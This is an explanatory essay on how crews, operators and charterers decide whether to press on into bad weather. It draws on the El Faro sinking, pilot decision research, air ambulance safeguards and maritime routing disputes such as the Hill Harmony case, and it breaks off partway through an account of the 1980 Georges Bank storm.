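A useful objection has up to four parts: a concern, the evidence for it, an alternative and a next step. For example, the mate of a ship about to enter a harbour over a shallow bar might say, "Captain, I'm worried about going in now. The pilot station reports a 4-metre swell on the bar, and our limit is 3. We could wait outside until six, when the tide turns. If you still want to go in, I'd like us to ring the office first."

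People often stop at the first part, and put it so gently that it sounds like conversation. The NTSB cites a 1999 NASA study by Fischer and Orasanu on how airline crew members would speak up about flying into a hidden thunderstorm. Junior crew members often used hints, preferences or questions, which were unlikely to change the senior pilot's mind. Direct commands worked better, and so did statements of a shared obligation, such as "We should turn left."

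The fourth part works only if the company has arranged it beforehand. A mate who rings the office may be risking a career if no rule allows the call. Some rules go further and give the junior person a veto, as with the joint release of an airline flight. Some airlines also have a "no fault" go-around rule. If the first officer asks to abandon a landing, the captain does so at once and nobody gets into trouble.

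The commander should in turn repeat the concern, look at the evidence and give a reason if he decides to continue. The decision is then his, and the crew should help him carry it out unless someone has a veto.

### The loss of El Faro

El Faro was a 40-year-old American cargo ship that carried containers, trailers and cars between Jacksonville, Florida, and San Juan, Puerto Rico. She left Jacksonville on the evening of 29 September 2015 with 33 people aboard. Tropical Storm Joaquin was about 600 nautical miles away, and forecasters had said it could become a hurricane the next day. The captain planned to follow his usual straight course, east of the Bahamas. He told the harbour pilot, "We're just gonna go out and shoot under it."

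Sailing was defensible. The NTSB judged the departure reasonable because the ship could make 20 knots, had more than a day before she would meet bad weather, and could escape through several deep channels in the Bahamas. A month earlier, the same captain had avoided Tropical Storm Erika by going down the Florida coast and through the Old Bahama Channel, north of Cuba, which added 160 nautical miles, or about eight hours. The straight course led into Joaquin's predicted path, so taking it was sensible only if he was prepared to divert.

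The captain preferred to follow the storm on the Bon Voyage System (BVS), a program with the same name as the one aboard Spirit of Discovery. BVS showed the storm and its forecast track on a map. The other main source was Sat-C, a satellite service that printed the National Hurricane Center's bulletins as text on the bridge. An officer then had to plot the coordinates by hand. Sat-C usually delivered a bulletin within minutes, while BVS delivered the same storm data about six hours later. The BVS files went only to the captain's email, so the data was even older by the time he opened them. The BVS supplier offered fresher storm updates, but El Faro had not signed up for them.

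On the morning of the 30th, a fault at the supplier made the lag worse. The 05:00 file repeated the previous one, so its storm data were at least 12 hours old. The captain and chief mate relied on it when they turned the ship seven degrees to the south. The captain called this "a good little diversion" and expected to pass about 60 miles south of the eye.

El Faro's captain had several chances to reconsider that day. The captain of a sister ship, El Yunque, emailed him that Joaquin was strengthening and moving south-west, and then that he had recorded a 100-knot gust while passing the storm. Investigators could not verify that figure. In the afternoon, when El Faro was close to the Northeast Providence Channel, which led to shelter, a Coast Guard aircraft broadcast a hurricane warning for the central Bahamas. El Faro's captain said "Wow" and kept going. When a sailor asked whether they might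 turn around, he answered, "No, no, no." At 17:47 he downloaded a BVS file whose storm data matched a bulletin that had reached the bridge at 10:56.

At about 19:00 he turned the ship another ten degrees to the south. An hour later he left the bridge, telling the third mate to call him if he saw anything he didn't like.

At 22:53 a new bulletin reported that Joaquin had winds of 100 knots, gusting to 120. The third mate rang the captain at 23:05, told him the storm was moving towards their track, and suggested he look at the forecast "if you have a chance". Eight minutes later he rang again with more precise figures, said the ship would be 22 miles from the centre at 04:00, and suggested heading south at 02:00. According to the mate, the captain thought they would be south of the storm by then. The mate told the sailor on watch that he trusted the captain, but that being 20 miles from 100-knot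 winds "doesn't even sound right".

The second mate took over at midnight and plotted a route south through the Crooked Island Passage. At 01:15 she heard on the radio that Joaquin had reached Category 3, and five minutes later she woke the captain and suggested turning straight south at 02:00. According to NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, a digest of the investigation, he told her to "run it", which meant keeping to the planned route. She steered east-south-east, towards the storm. At 02:47 she said they were "pretty much committed now".

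The captain returned at 04:09, saying he had slept "like a baby". At 04:45 he opened a BVS file that had been available since 23:04. Its storm data were nearly 12 hours old and put the centre to the north-west, with the ship moving away from it. Two minutes later a Sat-C bulletin put the centre on the other side of the ship, which was heading towards it. The captain remarked that they were getting "conflicting reports". He apparently didn't realise that the BVS data were half a day older.

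By then the wind was tilting the ship to starboard. Seawater entered a cargo hold through an open hatch, cars broke loose, and one of them probably smashed a seawater pipe. Just before 06:00 the captain turned the ship so that it would lean to port and the crew could reach the flooding. The turn most likely let air into the engine's oil supply, and the engine shut down. El Faro drifted side-on to the wind and flooded. The captain ordered the crew to abandon ship at 07:29, ten minutes before the voyage recorder stopped, and nobody survived.

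The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the captain did too little to avoid the hurricane, did not use the latest forecasts he had, and called the crew together too late. The contributing factors it listed included poor bridge resource management, the company's inadequate oversight and safety management, the flooding, the loss of propulsion and the lack of a damage control plan. It also found that the ship lacked suitable survival craft. The lifeboats were open, a type no longer allowed on new ships.

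### Nobody watching from shore

The company, TOTE, assigned nobody to follow its ships as they approached bad weather. Its managers did not receive BVS. It had once employed port captains to oversee the ships' operations, but a reorganisation removed them from the commercial fleet. A director told investigators that nobody in the company formally provided nautical oversight and that it relied on the ships' captains for that.

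Yet when Erika approached weeks before, the company's managers had asked El Faro's captain for his plans and his assessment of the risk. Nobody asked him anything about Joaquin, even after his noon report on the 30th mentioned precautions for a hurricane. Eight of nine other shipping companies that investigators surveyed said they contacted their captains directly or monitored correspondence about weather and routing.

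The investigation found no direct evidence that TOTE pressed the captain to keep to the schedule. However, customers in San Juan expected their cargo on time, the captain was rarely late, and he didn't know whether the company would give him a post on one of its new ships. On the 30th he asked the office whether he could take the longer, safer channel on the return voyage from Puerto Rico. He told the second mate that asking was a "professional courtesy". During Erika he had simply told the office his route, and the company's vice president had agreed.

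### Should the mates have been blunter?

Three of the four members of the NTSB's board voted to add a finding that the captain might have understood the situation better if the officers had put their concerns more assertively. The chairman, Robert Sumwalt, argued that a person whose message isn't getting through has to change how they deliver it.

The fourth member, T. Bella Dinh-Zarr, dissented. She argued that a call to the captain's cabin in the middle of the night is itself an urgent message, whatever its wording. The captain received three such calls in a little over two hours, and an investigator who had once commanded the ship told the board that a captain would normally come to the bridge after one.

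Dinh-Zarr's argument about the calls is more convincing. In his second call, the third mate gave the distance, the time, the wind speed and another course, which covers most of what an objection should contain. He could have added, "Please come up now." But the captain had already discounted another captain, the Coast Guard and several bulletins, so firmer wording might not have changed his mind.

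The majority's point fits the previous afternoon better, when everyone was awake and a safe channel was still close by. The mates and sailors discussed their doubts with one another for hours but did not raise them firmly with the captain. The chief mate, who might have been best placed to object, was helping to plot the course.

Most of all, the officers lacked an effective way to appeal after the captain refused. Overruling him on board would have been insubordination. TOTE had a designated person ashore, but he was overloaded with other duties, and a mate who rang him at 23:15 would have reached someone who had not been following the ship's progress towards the storm.

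### What the captain could have known

The table separates the information available to the captain from the information he could not get because of faulty equipment, missing training or the design of the weather services.

| Subject | What he could have known | What was hidden from him |
|---|---|---|
| Where the storm was | Sat-C bulletins on the bridge gave its latest reported position | BVS was usually six hours behind, and the company had not trained its officers in the program |
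| How strong it was | Bulletins, television, satellite radio, the Coast Guard and El Yunque all reported a hurricane | Sat-C did not carry intermediate bulletins, including the first to call Joaquin a hurricane, though the crew could have requested them by email |
| How far to trust the forecast | Over the previous five years, 24-hour forecasts of a storm's position had been wrong by 45 nautical miles on average | The forecast for the morning of the sinking was wrong by 62 miles a day ahead and by 180 miles two days ahead |
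| The wind at the ship | The feel of the wind and the state of the sea | The ship's wind gauge had not worked for two or three months |
| How far the ship could lean | That wind on her side would make her lean | The angle at which the engine would lose its oil, and the openings through which a leaning ship would flood |

The forecast error matters most for judging his original plan. He meant to pass 65 miles from the eye. An average error in the wrong direction would have cut that distance to 20 miles, and hurricane-force winds reached 30 miles from the centre that evening. He could have worked this out, and he had called the storm "crazy erratic".

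The lag in BVS helps explain why the captain felt comfortable at breakfast. It is a much weaker excuse after 23:13, when an officer read him the current figures over the telephone. The hidden limits of the engine and hull made his mistake more deadly than he had reason to expect.

### Why crews press on

The NTSB offers several explanations for the captain's persistence. He may have expected the storm to turn north and noticed only the evidence that supported this expectation. He had survived fierce weather in Alaska and the Atlantic, which may have made this storm seem ordinary. He may also have accepted more risk than usual because of the schedule and his job prospects.

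These explanations call for different remedies. A commander who misjudges the weather needs fresh information and a second opinion, while one who judges it correctly but is too eager to arrive needs fewer reasons to hurry. Experiments on pilots help to distinguish the two explanations, though they cannot show what a particular captain was thinking.

Most of this research concerns the mistake of continuing a flight by sight into cloud or poor visibility, where only instruments can show which way is up. *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane* covered seven quantitative studies, of which six were mainly about this mistake and one included it among several scenarios.

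A simulator study by Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) suggests that many pilots continue into bad weather because they misread it. Pilots on a cross-country flight met worsening weather either early or late, and the researchers measured how long and how far they flew into it before diverting. Those who met it early pressed on further and were more optimistic. The opposite would be expected if the main cause were reluctance to waste time and fuel already invested, which is the popular explanation for why weather accidents tend to happen further into a flight than other accidents do.

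In another simulator experiment, 36 licensed pilots each made two flights, one into deteriorating coastal weather and one over mountains with cloud building beneath them. They broke the visual flight rules on 42 percent of the flights. The distance they had already flown had some effect on whether they continued, which gives a little more support to investment as an explanation. Pilots who continued also differed from those who stopped in how dangerous they thought the situation was and how much danger they would accept, so misjudgement and willingness to take risks probably both contribute.

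To test the effect of motivation, Winter, Craig and Rice asked 454 general aviation pilots, mostly private and other non-airline pilots, how willing they would be to persist in different weather. They randomly assigned each pilot an internal reason to complete the flight, an external one or none. In *Assessing if Motivation Impacts General Aviation Pilots Persistence in Varying Weather Conditions*, which studies the same two factors, the weather had a clear effect and motivation on its own did not. Motivation made a small difference, mainly in marginal weather. Pilots answering questions don't face an impatient passenger, so the real effect of pressure could be larger.

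Professional pilots also press on in bad weather. *Brains scanned on final*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, cites 1999 MIT research on about 2,000 approaches in severe weather, in which two out of three airline crews chose to land. Some of those crews may have had good reasons to think the runway was safe, so the figure doesn't show how often landing was the wrong choice.

The experiments give more support to better information and second opinions than to simply telling crews not to hurry. They also suggest that the harm from pressure occurs in borderline conditions, where a commander can most easily persuade himself to go.

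### Air ambulances

Helicopter air ambulance pilots face most of these problems at once. The call may come at two in the morning, from a place where the pilot has never landed, for a patient who may die without help. The FAA's *Fast-Paced Flights, High-Stake Decisions* describes the aim of getting patients to hospital within the "golden hour" after an injury. Refusing such a flight is much harder than delaying routine cargo.

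American operators use several safeguards, some of which are required by law. The rule in Federal Register's *Helicopter Air Ambulance, Commercial Helicopter, and Part 91 Helicopter Operations* (2014) introduced most of them. It applies to any medical transport flight with a patient or medical staff aboard, under the definition in eCFR's *Helicopter Air Ambulance Equipment, Operations, and Training Requirements* (2014). It therefore covers the flight out to collect a patient if a nurse is on board.

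According to FAA (2025), the pilot must complete a preflight risk analysis before the first leg. The analysis covers the terrain, landing site and fuel, the weather along the whole route, and human factors such as fatigue and stressful events in the crew's lives. Each operator also needs a procedure for finding out whether another operator has already turned the flight down. If the risk exceeds a level the operator has set in advance, a manager must approve the flight.

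The check on earlier refusals addresses the risk that a hospital calls one operator after another until one accepts. If three operators would each wrongly accept one unsafe flight in ten, and their mistakes are independent, a hospital that tries all three has a 27 percent chance of finding one that will take an unsafe flight. That chance should fall if the second operator knows why the first refused.

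An operator with ten or more air ambulance helicopters must also have an operations control centre. Its specialists brief pilots on the weather, follow each flight and check the risk analysis. Before departure, the specialist must confirm in writing that, in their professional judgement, the flight can be made safely. This is similar to an airline dispatcher's signature, and it involves someone who is neither in the helicopter nor looking at the patient. Smaller operators aren't required to have a centre, although their pilots may need the second opinion just as much.

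Other safeguards are custom or company policy. Many crews follow the saying "three to go, one to say no", meaning the pilot, nurse and paramedic must all be willing to fly. Federal aviation rules let the pilot refuse but do not give the medical crew a veto. Many operators also withhold the patient's details until the pilot has decided, so the pilot hears where to go but not, for example, that the patient is a four-year-old with burns. This works best for the flight out, because the pilot has usually seen the patient by the return leg.

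Crews can also set decision points. A trade article in Vertical recommends agreeing beforehand on conditions that will trigger a review of the plan, for example when crossing a valley in poor weather. These are small-scale operating limits, and like other operating limits, they are weaker if only one person enforces them. *An analysis of a pilot’s adherence to their personal weather minimums* points out that a pilot's own limits reduce risk only if the pilot sticks to them.

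| Safeguard | Status in the United States | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Preflight risk analysis | Law for all air ambulance helicopter operators | Overlooked hazards and fatigue |
| Check on earlier refusals | Law, as part of the risk analysis | Shopping for a willing pilot |
| Operations control specialist | Law for operators with ten or more such helicopters | Misjudged weather, and a pilot deciding alone |
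| Any crew member may decline | Custom or company policy | Unspoken doubts |
| Patient details kept from the pilot | Custom or company policy | The wish to save a particular person |
| Decision points during the flight | Custom or company policy | Drifting on without deciding |

There is little evidence that these measures prevent crashes. The FAA article quotes praise for the risk analysis as a great step, which is encouraging but doesn't measure its effect. Even if accident rates fell, it would be hard to tell why, because the 2014 rule also changed weather minimums, equipment and pilot testing. The case for the customs rests mainly on reasoning. Not knowing about the burned child probably makes it easier to refuse, but motivation had only a small effect in the pilot survey, so this measure alone may not help much. The specialist's check probably deserves the most confidence, because it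 addresses misjudged weather as well as pressure.

### Keeping the timetable out of it

In January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California after part of its tail control mechanism failed, killing all 88 people aboard. The NTSB later recommended that the FAA instruct airlines not to suggest that pilots keep flying to protect the schedule. It also wanted dispatchers and maintenance staff to be better trained to help pilots whose aircraft had a dangerous malfunction.

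The same reasoning applies to weather. A pilot approaching a line of storms needs to know about fuel, alternatives and what other crews have found. A reminder that the aircraft has to be in Seattle by six doesn't help the pilot judge safety. A dispatcher may still recommend continuing when that is safer, as it can be if the weather behind the aircraft is worse.

The FAA's 2010 guidance on operational control advises airlines to separate business management clearly from operational control in their manuals. It says business objectives must not override the safety concerns of the captain or dispatcher. Airlines can follow this guidance or meet the regulations in another acceptable way.

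Nobody appears to have urged El Faro's captain to hurry, but a captain can feel pressure from a schedule even when no one mentions it, so telling managers to keep quiet would not have been enough. It is better for the company to tell the captain explicitly, before he has to ask, that it will accept the delay. A message on the morning of the 30th offering him the Old Bahama Channel might have done more good than any rule about what managers may say.

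### Too many people who can say no

Operators worry that giving more people a veto will cause more needless cancellations, and the arithmetic supports this. The table extends the earlier calculation for a pilot and a dispatcher to more people, using the same invented error rate of one in ten and again assuming that mistakes are independent.

| People with a veto | Unsafe flights accepted | Safe flights refused |
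|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 34% |

The second veto prevents nine of every hundred unsafe flights. The fourth prevents fewer than one in a thousand, but it stops about seven more of every hundred safe flights. Since most proposed flights are presumably safe, that means many needless cancellations. If the flight is an air ambulance, the patient may have to go by road and arrive too late.

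The model exaggerates the problem in one respect, by assuming that a paramedic assesses the weather independently of the pilot. Paramedics usually go along with the pilot's assessment and speak up only when they notice something particular, such as a pilot who has been yawning since midnight. Because they seldom use their veto, it does little harm, but their deference also makes it a weaker safeguard than the second column indicates, as the conversations on El Faro's bridge show.

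It therefore makes sense to give a full veto to one or two people who have different information, and to let everyone else force a pause. During a pause, the commander might have to look at the latest forecast, answer the objection and record a reason before going on. On an air ambulance this could take two minutes. On El Faro, a rule could have required the captain to come to the bridge whenever an officer asked to change course for weather. He would have lost some sleep and could still have refused to turn, but he would have had the chart in front of him when he decided.

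The veto should also be broader where stopping does little harm. A go-around takes an airliner a few minutes and some fuel, so it is reasonable for the first officer to be able to demand one without giving a reason. Turning a ship back in mid-ocean takes far more time and fuel and can be dangerous, so there is a good argument for a pause and a call ashore instead.

Operators can check whether refusals have become too frequent by recording each one with its reason and later comparing it with the actual weather. Some refusals will look unnecessary afterwards even though they were right on the information available. If most of these come from one base or involve a forecast that is repeatedly too pessimistic, the operator should correct the forecast or the limit without restricting the right to refuse.

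## When a captain refuses a recommended route

When the master of a hired merchant ship refuses a route, the company hiring the ship usually pays for the refusal. Under a time charter, the shipowner provides the ship, master and crew, while the charterer, often a trading firm or another shipping line, pays hire by the day and buys the fuel. Each extra day at sea costs the charterer another day's hire, so many charterers pay a weather routing service to find the fastest safe passage and order the master to follow it. But the master is responsible for the ship's safety, and the owner may have its own routing service.

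The cost-loss rule assumes that whoever pays for a precaution also suffers the loss it prevents. But under a time charter, the charterer pays for the longer route, while the owner pays for most storm damage to the ship. If each considered only its own costs, the charterer would almost never choose the longer route and the owner almost always would, even with the same forecast.

A 1985 New York arbitration concerned a voyage by the Andros Mentor from Vancouver to the Philippines. The charterer ordered the master to follow a routing service's instructions, but he took a more southerly route recommended by the owner's routing service. It was about 688 miles longer, but he believed from earlier Pacific crossings that it would be safer and more economical. The charterer deducted the extra time from the hire. Disputes of this kind often start when a charterer withholds hire and the owner brings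 a claim to recover it.

### The Hill Harmony

The leading English case concerns the Hill Harmony, a bulk carrier. Whistler had chartered her and then hired her out to Kawasaki, so it stood in the owner's place. According to *Navigation or Employment?*, a note in a maritime law journal, she made two loaded voyages from Vancouver to Japan in 1994, one in January and February and one in April and May.

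Ocean Routes, a weather routing company, advised taking the great circle, the shortest route over the globe, which curves north across the Pacific. The charterers ordered the master to follow it on two voyages, but both times he took the rhumb line, which keeps a constant compass bearing and runs further south. According to *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, his choice added about 7.7 days and 1,200 miles to the first voyage and four days and 900 miles to the second. The charterers claimed almost $90,000 for the lost time and extra fuel.

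The master's reason was that he had met heavy weather on the great circle route the previous October. The arbitrators heard no witnesses and had only a sketchy statement from him, which mentioned unspecified weather damage. Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2000), a marine insurer's bulletin, refers to typhoons and substantial damage. He gave the same reason for a winter crossing and a spring one, so it can't have depended much on either forecast.

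The charter was on a standard form that required the captain to proceed "with the utmost despatch" and obey the charterers' orders "as regards employment", meaning the use of the ship. The owner's side remained responsible for navigation. The contract also incorporated the Hague Rules, which excuse a shipowner from liability for loss caused by the captain's "act, neglect, or default" in navigating the ship. If choosing the route counted as navigation, Whistler would owe nothing, even if the captain had chosen badly.

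| Decided by | In favour of | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators, by a majority | Charterers | The master had to follow the routing order, and one bad voyage months earlier did not justify refusing |
| High Court | Owner's side | Charterers decide where the ship goes, and the master decides how she gets there |
| Court of Appeal | Owner's side | A master who chooses a course in good faith to protect the ship from bad weather is navigating |
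| House of Lords, December 2000 | Charterers | The choice of ocean route is part of using the ship, unless safety requires otherwise |

In the High Court, Mr Justice Clarke saw no difference in principle between an order to pass one side of an island instead of the other, which is plainly about navigation, and an order to cross the Pacific by a particular route. But the route across the Pacific largely determines when the ship arrives, which is what the charterer is paying for.

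The Lords gave more weight to this commercial purpose. In the extracts in Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001), Lord Hobhouse treats the choice of ocean route as a matter of scheduling the ship and exploiting her earning capacity, and navigation as a matter of seamanship. Lord Bingham held that charterers may direct the route as well as the destination, "subject to safety considerations and the specific terms of the charter".

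Lord Hobhouse wrote that wanting to avoid heavy weather was not a good enough reason to refuse, because "Vessels are designed and built to be able to sail safely in heavy weather." He pointed out that 360 vessels had taken the northern route over three months. That figure is better evidence that the route was normal than one master's memory of one October, but it doesn't show how many vessels were damaged or whether a particular ship with a particular cargo should have taken the route.

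The Lords left the master in charge of safety. He may refuse an order that exposes the ship to a risk the owners have not agreed to bear, and in extreme situations he must. The arbitrators had found no such risk, so the Lords restored their award. Whistler could not rely on the Hague Rules either, because the master had chosen not to do what the contract required, which was not an error of seamanship.

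Some maritime lawyers find that last step unconvincing. Lord, Box and Lawson, in *Negligence, Incompetence, Deviation and Unseaworthiness*, call "employment" versus "navigation" a false dichotomy. In their view, some decisions are both, and the task is to work out which kinds of navigation a charterer may control. They also find it odd to say that choosing a route for fear of bad weather has nothing to do with navigation, even if the fear was groundless.

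The objection has force because English judges have treated deciding when to leave port, given the wind and tide, as navigation. On that view, a master who waits in Vancouver for a gale to pass is navigating, but one who leaves at once and steers south of it may not be. Older cases do support the House of Lords, though. In a 1915 case that Lord and colleagues cite, a master stayed in Corunna for 23 days, partly because he did not want to face the Bay of Biscay in winter. The court held that this was not an error of navigation.

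The result is settled, whatever the merits of the labels, but commentary written before December 2000 gives the opposite answer. In August 2000, Steamship Mutual was still telling shipowners that a charterer's routing order did not bind the master.

### A weather report six months late

A reason for refusing a recommended route can be too old to justify the refusal, as the master's was in the Hill Harmony case, or too new, as the owners' was in London Arbitration 11/25, a dispute published without the ship's name.

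In *London Arbitration 11/25* (2025), reported in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, a ship was sailing from Qingdao in China to Nanaimo in Canada. The owners claimed US$73,945.02 in unpaid hire, which the charterers had withheld partly because they said the ship had left the agreed route. According to the law firm Lester Aldridge, the contract allowed one crew change on the way, at Nagasaki. The owners asked the charterers' routing company for a new route via Wakayama, further east in Japan, so they could change the crew there. The company provided one, but on 12 September it advised a northerly course to avoid a developing storm. The master instead went through the Kanmon Strait, between Honshu and Kyushu, and described this as quicker and safer. The charterers said the master's route added about 320 miles, 1.192 days and 21.297 tonnes of fuel.

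About six months later the owners obtained a report from another routing agency, which considered the Kanmon Strait the better choice. The arbitrator rejected it because its wording was tentative and the master could not have relied on a report that did not yet exist. The owners had also not mentioned safety when they asked for a new route, and the routing company had expected the storm to enter the Sea of Japan several days after the ship had passed. The arbitrator found that the owners had never intended to follow the recommended route because it didn't suit their crew change, and made them pay for the extra time and fuel. The charterers' separate claim that the ship had been too slow failed.

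Excluding hindsight also protects cautious masters. If a forecast shows 10-metre waves and the storm then fades, the charterer should not be able to cite the calm sea as proof that the refusal was wrong. Tribunals can be sceptical of later reconstructions from either side. In EGA Legal's *London Arbitration 2/24*, the charterers did not volunteer the routing report from the voyage and relied on their expert's reconstruction. Their allegations failed in full, although the owners' logs were partly illegible.

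The 2025 award leaves open the case of a master who refuses a route because he wants to change the crew, when the route really is dangerous. Lord Hobhouse's test concerns the risk to which an order exposes the ship, so on a literal reading the master's motive is irrelevant. The arbitrator in 11/25 found neither a safety motive nor a danger, and so did not have to decide which of the two matters. Another tribunal could disagree anyway, since arbitration awards do not bind later tribunals, and only about 10 percent of London awards are ever published (Krikris, 2025, *Reflections on speed and performance claims (Part II)*).

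### A reason that will stand up

UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony*, another insurer's guide, states the working rule that a master who disagrees with the recommended route needs a sound reason linked to safety, and that owners bear the cost if they cannot justify the master's decision. In practice, the reason should be specific to the ship and the forecast, and the master should have it before changing course and write it down.

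Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *London Arbitration 6/25* (2025) reports a refusal that met the standard. The ship was bound from Terneuzen in the Netherlands to Jacksonville, Florida. The master agreed to the charterers' shorter route through the Pentland Firth, north of Scotland, and set out on it, but then turned back and went through the English Channel to avoid force 9 winds and waves of more than 10 metres. According to EGA Legal's *Case Summaries*, the tribunal dismissed the charterers' claim and held that his earlier agreement did not stop him from changing his mind. That is sensible, because masters would have good reason not to agree to a route if they could never change their minds later.

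By the same standard, the master of the Andros Mentor had a stronger case than the master of the Hill Harmony, since a professional service had recommended his route before he took it. His earlier crossings would count for little. So would his view that the longer route was more economical, because the charterer was entitled to judge that for itself. Much would depend on whether the owner's service had identified a danger on the shorter route or only preferred the longer one. In Reefer Express v Cool Carriers, which the Lords mentioned, New York arbitrators also held that a master could not take a longer voyage against the charterers' orders, on facts that UK P&I Club considers less favourable to the charterers.

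West P&I's *Charterparty Considerations* (2026) advises that a master with reasonable doubts about an order's safety may take a reasonable time to assess it before deciding whether to obey. He can use that time to ask the routing service what it has assumed about the ship.

The log is the natural place to record the result. London arbitrators have long preferred the weather in the ship's log to the weather reported by the charterer's routing company, according to West P&I. That preference comes from disputes about ships' speed, but a tribunal judging a refusal also needs to know what the weather was. Here is an invented entry that would probably fail:

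> 16 January, 08:20. Heavy weather expected on great circle. Ship suffered damage on this route in October. Proceeding by southerly route for safety of ship, crew and cargo.

Any master could have written this about any ship, and could have written it before leaving port. It gives no wave height and no limit, and the reason is almost the one the Lords rejected. The following entry, for the same invented voyage, would stand a much better chance:

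> 16 January, 08:20 UTC. At 06:00 the routing service recommended staying on the great circle. It forecasts 9 m significant waves there on the port beam for 30 hours from noon tomorrow. We carry timber on deck, and the lashing calculations allow for a 20-degree roll. Yesterday we rolled 17 degrees in 5 m waves from the same side. Slowing to 8 knots would still put us in 8 m waves. I am altering south now and will rejoin the recommended track on the 19th. The forecast for the southern route is 5 m waves on the bow. The detour adds about 150 miles and half a day. At 08:15 I told the charterers and the routing service, and asked if they see a shorter safe route. I will review the decision with the 18:00 forecast.

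A tribunal might still disagree, perhaps because an expert thinks the lashings would have held. But it could see what the master knew and why he thought the risk was too high for this ship. The detour is also no longer than the danger requires, whereas the Hill Harmony's master abandoned the northern route for the whole crossing. The message to the charterers matters as much as the log entry, because the log belongs to the owner's side and the charterers have their own copy of the message.

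The timber is a better reason to refuse the route than a defect in the ship would be. If a hatch cover leaked, the master should certainly avoid 9-metre waves, but the charterers could reply that the owner should have supplied a sound ship.

### Does the bill weaken the master's discretion?

International safety law forbids owners and charterers from obstructing a master's decision that is necessary for safety, but any extra days at sea after a refusal still cost money. If the owner has to pay whenever a tribunal finds a refusal unjustified, the master may become reluctant to refuse at all.

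The worry is reasonable, because the owner employs the master. Russell (2026), of the marine insurer Gard, warns that a master may feel commercial pressure to sail. The case note *Whistler International Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd (The Hill Harmony)* says that, under the Lords' ruling, the master's own perception of the route's safety was "not determinative", so an honest belief is no defence. He also cannot easily predict how a dispute will end. Whistler won in two courts and lost in the third, more than six years after the voyages. A master who cares about his next contract may conclude that following the charterer's order is the safer choice for him, especially in borderline weather, where his reasons for refusing are hardest to prove.

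On the other hand, the rule imposes liability only for refusals that safety did not require. The Court of Appeal's ruling had left charterers "at the mercy of masters", as *Rights to Routes* put it, unless they negotiated a special clause. Many would presumably have done so, and clauses drafted by charterers might have left masters less freedom than the Lords' ruling did.

The invented figures from the grain ship example suggest how strong the financial pressure is. Suppose again that the longer route costs 50,000 in hire and fuel, and a storm on the shorter one would do 2,000,000 of damage. A company that bore both costs would have the same threshold as before, taking the longer route when the chance of a storm exceeded 2.5 percent. An owner that never had to pay for the detour would take it at any chance at all. If the owner expects to lose one arbitration in five even when the master had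 a good reason, the detour costs it 10,000 on average, and its threshold becomes 0.5 percent, which is still more cautious than the company's.

Insurance can reverse this. If insurers paid 90 percent of the damage, the owner would lose only 200,000 in the storm, and its threshold would rise to 5 percent. The figures also leave out the master's job and injuries to the crew, which may matter more to him than either sum.

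The published awards cannot show whether masters have become more timid since 2000, because a master who reluctantly follows a bad route and arrives safely leaves no dispute to arbitrate. The case for making the owner pay is still fairly strong, since otherwise the charterer pays whenever a master simply prefers calm water. But this does harm if the owner passes the pressure on to the master. An owner can prevent much of that harm by promising in writing that a master who records an honest safety reason at the time will not suffer for it, even if a tribunal later makes the company pay.

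## Answering for the decision after an accident

An arbitrator in a charter dispute only decides who pays for the longer route. After a fatal accident, up to four kinds of inquiry may examine the same go/no-go decision, often at the same time, and they can reach different conclusions without any being wrong.

| Inquiry | Main question | What it takes to answer | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
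| Safety investigation | Why did this happen, and how can others avoid it? | Enough evidence to explain the events, with any doubts stated | Recommendations |
| Licensing action | Did this person break a rule or prove unfit to hold a licence? | Usually proof that it is more likely than not | Suspension or loss of the licence |
| Civil claim | Who must pay for the loss? | Usually proof, again more likely than not, that somebody breached a duty and so caused the loss | Damages |
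| Criminal case | Did this person commit a crime? | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A fine or prison |

Suppose a captain sails into a storm on a poor forecast and passengers die. Safety investigators may list the decision to sail as a cause even if most captains would have made it, because they want to change what most captains do. Their finding does not prove negligence. The licensing authority has no case if the captain broke no rule and showed ordinary competence. A civil court may find the captain careless and make the company pay. A criminal court may acquit on the same evidence because it has to be more certain, so an acquittal does not prove that the decision was good.

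The law also keeps safety investigations separate from court cases. Under the British regulations quoted in MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the foundering of the sailing yacht Bayesian* (2026), the sole objective of a safety investigation is to prevent future accidents. Nobody may use the report in court proceedings about liability unless the chief inspector or a court decides otherwise. American law similarly keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of civil suits for damages. A deckhand who expects an investigator's report to help convict him has good reason to say little. The drawback is that a court may have to establish the same facts again, years later, with rival experts.

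Licensing cases are even narrower. The pilots of the 2004 Delta shuttle flight kept their certificates because the FAA had not proved that the fuel rule required the extra fuel. If the plane had run out of fuel and crashed, that ruling would not have stopped a passenger from suing.

### What an adviser owes

An adviser with no power to decide can still have legal duties. Under American law, someone who undertakes to provide a service that others need for their safety must generally take reasonable care in providing it. For a weather adviser, that means care both in preparing the forecast and in passing it on.

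A Texas court applied this to the National Weather Service in 1972, after a fishing vessel sank in a storm the service had not predicted. According to Tauro (1984), in *Brown v. United States*, the court held that the service had to use due care in gathering information, forecasting and making its forecasts available. The court ruled for the service and held that a wrong forecast is not in itself evidence of fault, which seems right because careful forecasters are often wrong.

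The government can also be liable when a controller fails to pass on information. Tauro describes *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines* (1967), in which a controller failed to tell an incoming aircraft that visibility had dropped from a mile to three-quarters of a mile. The aircraft crashed, and the courts held the government liable. The controller had no say in whether the pilot landed, but had information the pilot needed.

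A commercial weather service owes similar care, and its contract may add to that duty or limit what it has to pay. It is less clear who owes that care when software produces the advice. A government forecaster may have a defence that no company has.

### The broken weather buoy

Just before noon on Friday 21 November 1980, two lobster boats, the Sea Fever and the Fairwind, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank, a fishing ground about 100 miles offshore. The National Weather Service had forecast westerly winds of 10 to 20 knots there on Saturday. At 10:39 that night it still expected no more than 25 knots the next day.

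When the first gale warning came before dawn on Saturday, the boats were already in the gale. They could not turn back because it was blowing from the direction of home. At 11:00 the service was forecasting winds of 40 to 50 knots, but the Sea Fever's captain estimated 70 to 80, with seas of 30 to 50 feet. The Fairwind sank and three of her four crew died. A man on the Sea Fever also died when the storm threw him overboard.

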